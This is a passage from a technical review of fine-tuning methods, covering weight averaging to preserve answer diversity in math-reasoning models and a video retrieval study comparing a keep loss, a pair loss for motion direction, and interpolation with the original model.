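Forgetting can also mean that a model loses variety in its answers. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, using small models fine-tuned on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Users of such models often generate several solutions and keep the best, so two scores matter: pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

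Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each of two problems, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With four attempts per problem, the first model's score rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, but the second's stays at 50%. Long fine-tuning pushed models toward the second pattern. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell, because the models repeated nearly the same solution on each attempt.

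Dang and colleagues averaged the final model with a checkpoint saved after the first of ten passes through the data, rather than with the pretrained model. For some values of α, the average had a higher pass@1 than the final model and a higher pass@k than the early checkpoint. Stopping training early could not do this, because it raised pass@k but lowered pass@1, and sampling answers more randomly could not do it either. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the average with α = 0.5 did 5 to 7% better than the final model when a reward model or a majority vote chose among several attempts. Averaging also raised pass@1 and pass@k for a larger model fine-tuned on general reasoning and tested on problems from a different mathematics competition.

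Reinforcement learning also reached a higher pass@1 with less data when it started from the averaged model than from either the early or the final checkpoint. A simplified model by Dang and colleagues, with several equally good answers and one bad one, suggests a reason. They prove that reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model keeps the good answers in their original proportions relative to one another. The penalty can therefore preserve variety but cannot restore variety that earlier training destroyed, whereas averaging with an earlier checkpoint can. This suggests that developers could also combine the methods by averaging first and then continuing training.

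### Teaching a video model the direction of motion

Oyama and colleagues' study of video search is the most complete test outside image classification. They used Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, which turns video clips and text queries into vectors and returns the clips whose vectors are closest to the query's. The model is good at finding clips from descriptions of what is visible but poor at distinguishing pushing a cup from pulling it. On RTime, a dataset of clips whose meaning changes when they are played backwards, it ranked the right clip first for 89.5% of queries. This fell to 55.5% on RTime Hard, which adds a reversed copy of every clip to the collection.

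Plain training taught the model to match texts to clips, with reversed and shuffled clips as wrong answers. It used LoRA on the middle layers. Oyama and colleagues then added two losses. The keep loss holds the vectors close to those of the original model:

[1 − cos(v, v₀)] + [1 − cos(t, t₀)]

Here v and t are the current vectors for a clip and a text, and v₀ and t₀ are the original ones. This is a form of self-distillation with a fixed teacher.

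The pair loss teaches direction. Let v′ be the vector of the reversed clip and t′ that of the text describing it. Each text should match its own clip better than the other one, so both of these margins should be positive:

m = ⟨v, t⟩ − ⟨v′, t⟩ and m′ = ⟨v′, t′⟩ − ⟨v, t′⟩

The loss is the average of ln(1 + exp(−m/0.05)) and the same expression for m′, so it is large when a margin is negative. The two margins add up to ⟨v − v′, t − t′⟩. Training therefore moves the two clips apart in the direction that already separates their descriptions. In the original model, the average distance was 0.67 between the two descriptions and only 0.29 between the two clips. With both losses, the distance between the clips grew to 0.45.

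In the next table, general retrieval is the share of queries for which the right clip ranks first, averaged over six benchmarks of ordinary descriptions. CiA-Charades and CiA-EPIC test whether the model can tell opposite actions apart in datasets it was not trained on. All results are averages over three training runs.

| Model | General | RTime Hard | CiA-Charades | CiA-EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
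| Original | 58.4 | 55.5 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| Plain training | 54.7 | 57.8 | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| Plain, α = 0.75 | 57.5 | 60.5 | 70.4 | 73.4 |
| Plain, α = 0.5 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 68.6 | 70.2 |
| Plain, α = 0.25 | 59.1 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 66.4 |
| L2-SP | 56.6 | 56.4 | 67.3 | 68.0 |
| Weak keep loss | 58.1 | 59.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| Standard keep loss | 58.4 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 69.4 |
| Standard keep loss and pair loss | 58.4 | 63.2 | 72.4 | 75.3 |

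Plain training improves recognition of direction but lowers general retrieval by 3.7 points. Interpolation at α = 0.5 recovers all of that loss and raises the RTime Hard score above those of both original models, but it loses part of the gain on the CiA tests.

### The keep loss replaces interpolation, and the pair loss adds to it

Neither the keep loss alone nor interpolating the plain model is clearly better, and the result depends on the strength of the keep loss. At the standard strength, the keep-loss model is about 2 points behind the interpolated plain model on all three tests of direction when both have the same general retrieval, estimated using a straight line between neighbouring values of α. With the weaker keep loss, the model is 1.5 points behind on RTime Hard, about level on CiA-Charades and 1.4 points ahead on CiA-EPIC.

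The match is closer when training includes the pair loss. Oyama and colleagues trained a model with the pair loss but without the keep loss, which again lowered general retrieval to 54.7, and then interpolated it with the original. At equal general retrieval, the model trained with both losses led the interpolated model by only 0.4 points on RTime Hard, 0.3 on CiA-Charades and 0.9 on CiA-EPIC. Differences this small could be due to chance, so the keep loss and interpolation look like substitutes.

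The pair loss produces gains that interpolation alone does not. At equal general retrieval performance, the model trained with both losses beats the interpolated plain model by 2.4 points on RTime Hard, 3.2 on CiA-Charades and 3.9 on CiA-EPIC. It also leads by 3.2 points on a simple choice between a clip and its reversed copy. The 95% confidence intervals for all four differences exclude zero.

That comparison changes two things at once, because the leading model also has the keep loss and is not interpolated. Subtracting the small differences in the earlier comparison isolates the effect of the pair loss. When both models are interpolated, the pair loss adds about 2 points on RTime Hard and about 3 on each CiA test. The gains add up because the model learns more about direction from the pair loss, and interpolation restores general retrieval.

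The measured gain depends on the baseline, as it did with the image classifiers. The pair loss gains 4.6 points on RTime Hard over a model with only the keep loss, almost twice its lead over the interpolated plain model.

The gain also has limits. On SSv2-Template, where the queries are action descriptions that also appeared in training, the model with both losses scores 51.9, about 4 points below the interpolated plain model. On CiA-Charades, it is 5.1 points worse than the original model at telling apart actions that are not opposites.

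One variant of the pair loss aligns the direction of the difference between the clips with that of the difference between the texts, but doesn't reward a larger distance. The model trained with this variant was on the plain model's interpolation curve. When the loss was given five times the weight, the model was above the curve.

Training with both losses beats interpolation less consistently when it updates all the language model's weights instead of using LoRA. In that setting, plain training lowers general retrieval to 50.1, and interpolation at α = 0.5 brings it back to 56.7. At equal general retrieval, training with both losses scores 2.9 points higher than interpolation on CiA-Charades, but the two don't clearly differ on RTime Hard or CiA-EPIC.

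Oyama and colleagues chose the strengths of both losses on the test benchmarks. As a check, they applied a selection rule to 450 clips held out from training, and it picked the same settings. This is weak support, because the four candidates were nearly tied, the rule broke ties in favour of the stronger keep loss, and the researchers already knew some of the held-out results when they wrote the rule. The choice hardly matters, though, because the four candidates scored between 63.1 and 64.1 on RTime Hard, all well above the best interpolated plain model at 61.0. Picking α on the test data is not a problem either, because the comparison covers the whole curve.

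Oyama and colleagues also interpolated a model trained with the keep loss, but they do not list its retrieval scores, so it is unclear whether interpolation adds anything after the keep loss. Interpolation would have little general retrieval performance to restore, since the keep loss already holds it at its original level.

### Closeness of outputs and closeness of weights

Interpolation and the keep loss preserve general retrieval in different ways, so Oyama and colleagues looked for what they have in common. They compared 82 models from 28 training variants, including different loss strengths, learning rates and values of α. For each model, they measured how far the weights had moved and the average cosine similarity between its clip vectors and the original ones. General retrieval correlated much more strongly with vector similarity (0.92) than with distance in weights (−0.47). After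 they accounted for vector similarity, distance in weights had no clear relation to general retrieval.

| Model | Distance in weights | Closeness of vectors | General retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 2.14 | 0.81 | 54.7 |
| Plain, α = 0.5 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 58.9 |
| L2-SP | 0.37 | 0.90 | 56.6 |
| Keep loss and pair loss | 2.02 | 0.98 | 58.4 |

L2-SP kept the weights about three times closer to the original than interpolation did, yet it preserved less of the model's general retrieval ability and did worse on all three tests of direction. This supports the argument that distance in weights is a poor measure of how differently two networks behave. But the test may be somewhat unfair to L2-SP, because Oyama and colleagues tried only two penalty strengths and applied the penalty to the two matrices that make up each LoRA update, not to the update itself.

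With the keep loss, the weights moved almost as far as in plain training but in a different direction. The cosine between the keep-loss update and the plain-training update was 0.17, compared with 0.29 between two plain training runs. Self-distillation and interpolation gave exactly the same weights in the linear model of CLIP, but here a similar pair of methods reached different weights with nearly the same retrieval scores.

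The correlation does not prove that closeness preserves general retrieval. Many of the variants use the keep loss, which raises closeness directly. Closeness is also hard to separate from another measure, the share of each clip's nearest neighbours that stays the same. The training data included clips from one of the six general benchmarks, but when Oyama and colleagues left those clips out, training with both losses still kept general retrieval at 57.4, while plain training lowered it to 49.7.

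Closeness to the original model also cannot explain the whole effect of interpolation, because the interpolated plain model outscores the original on general retrieval (59.1 at α = 0.25, compared with 58.4). The extra 0.7 points must come from something that plain training added.
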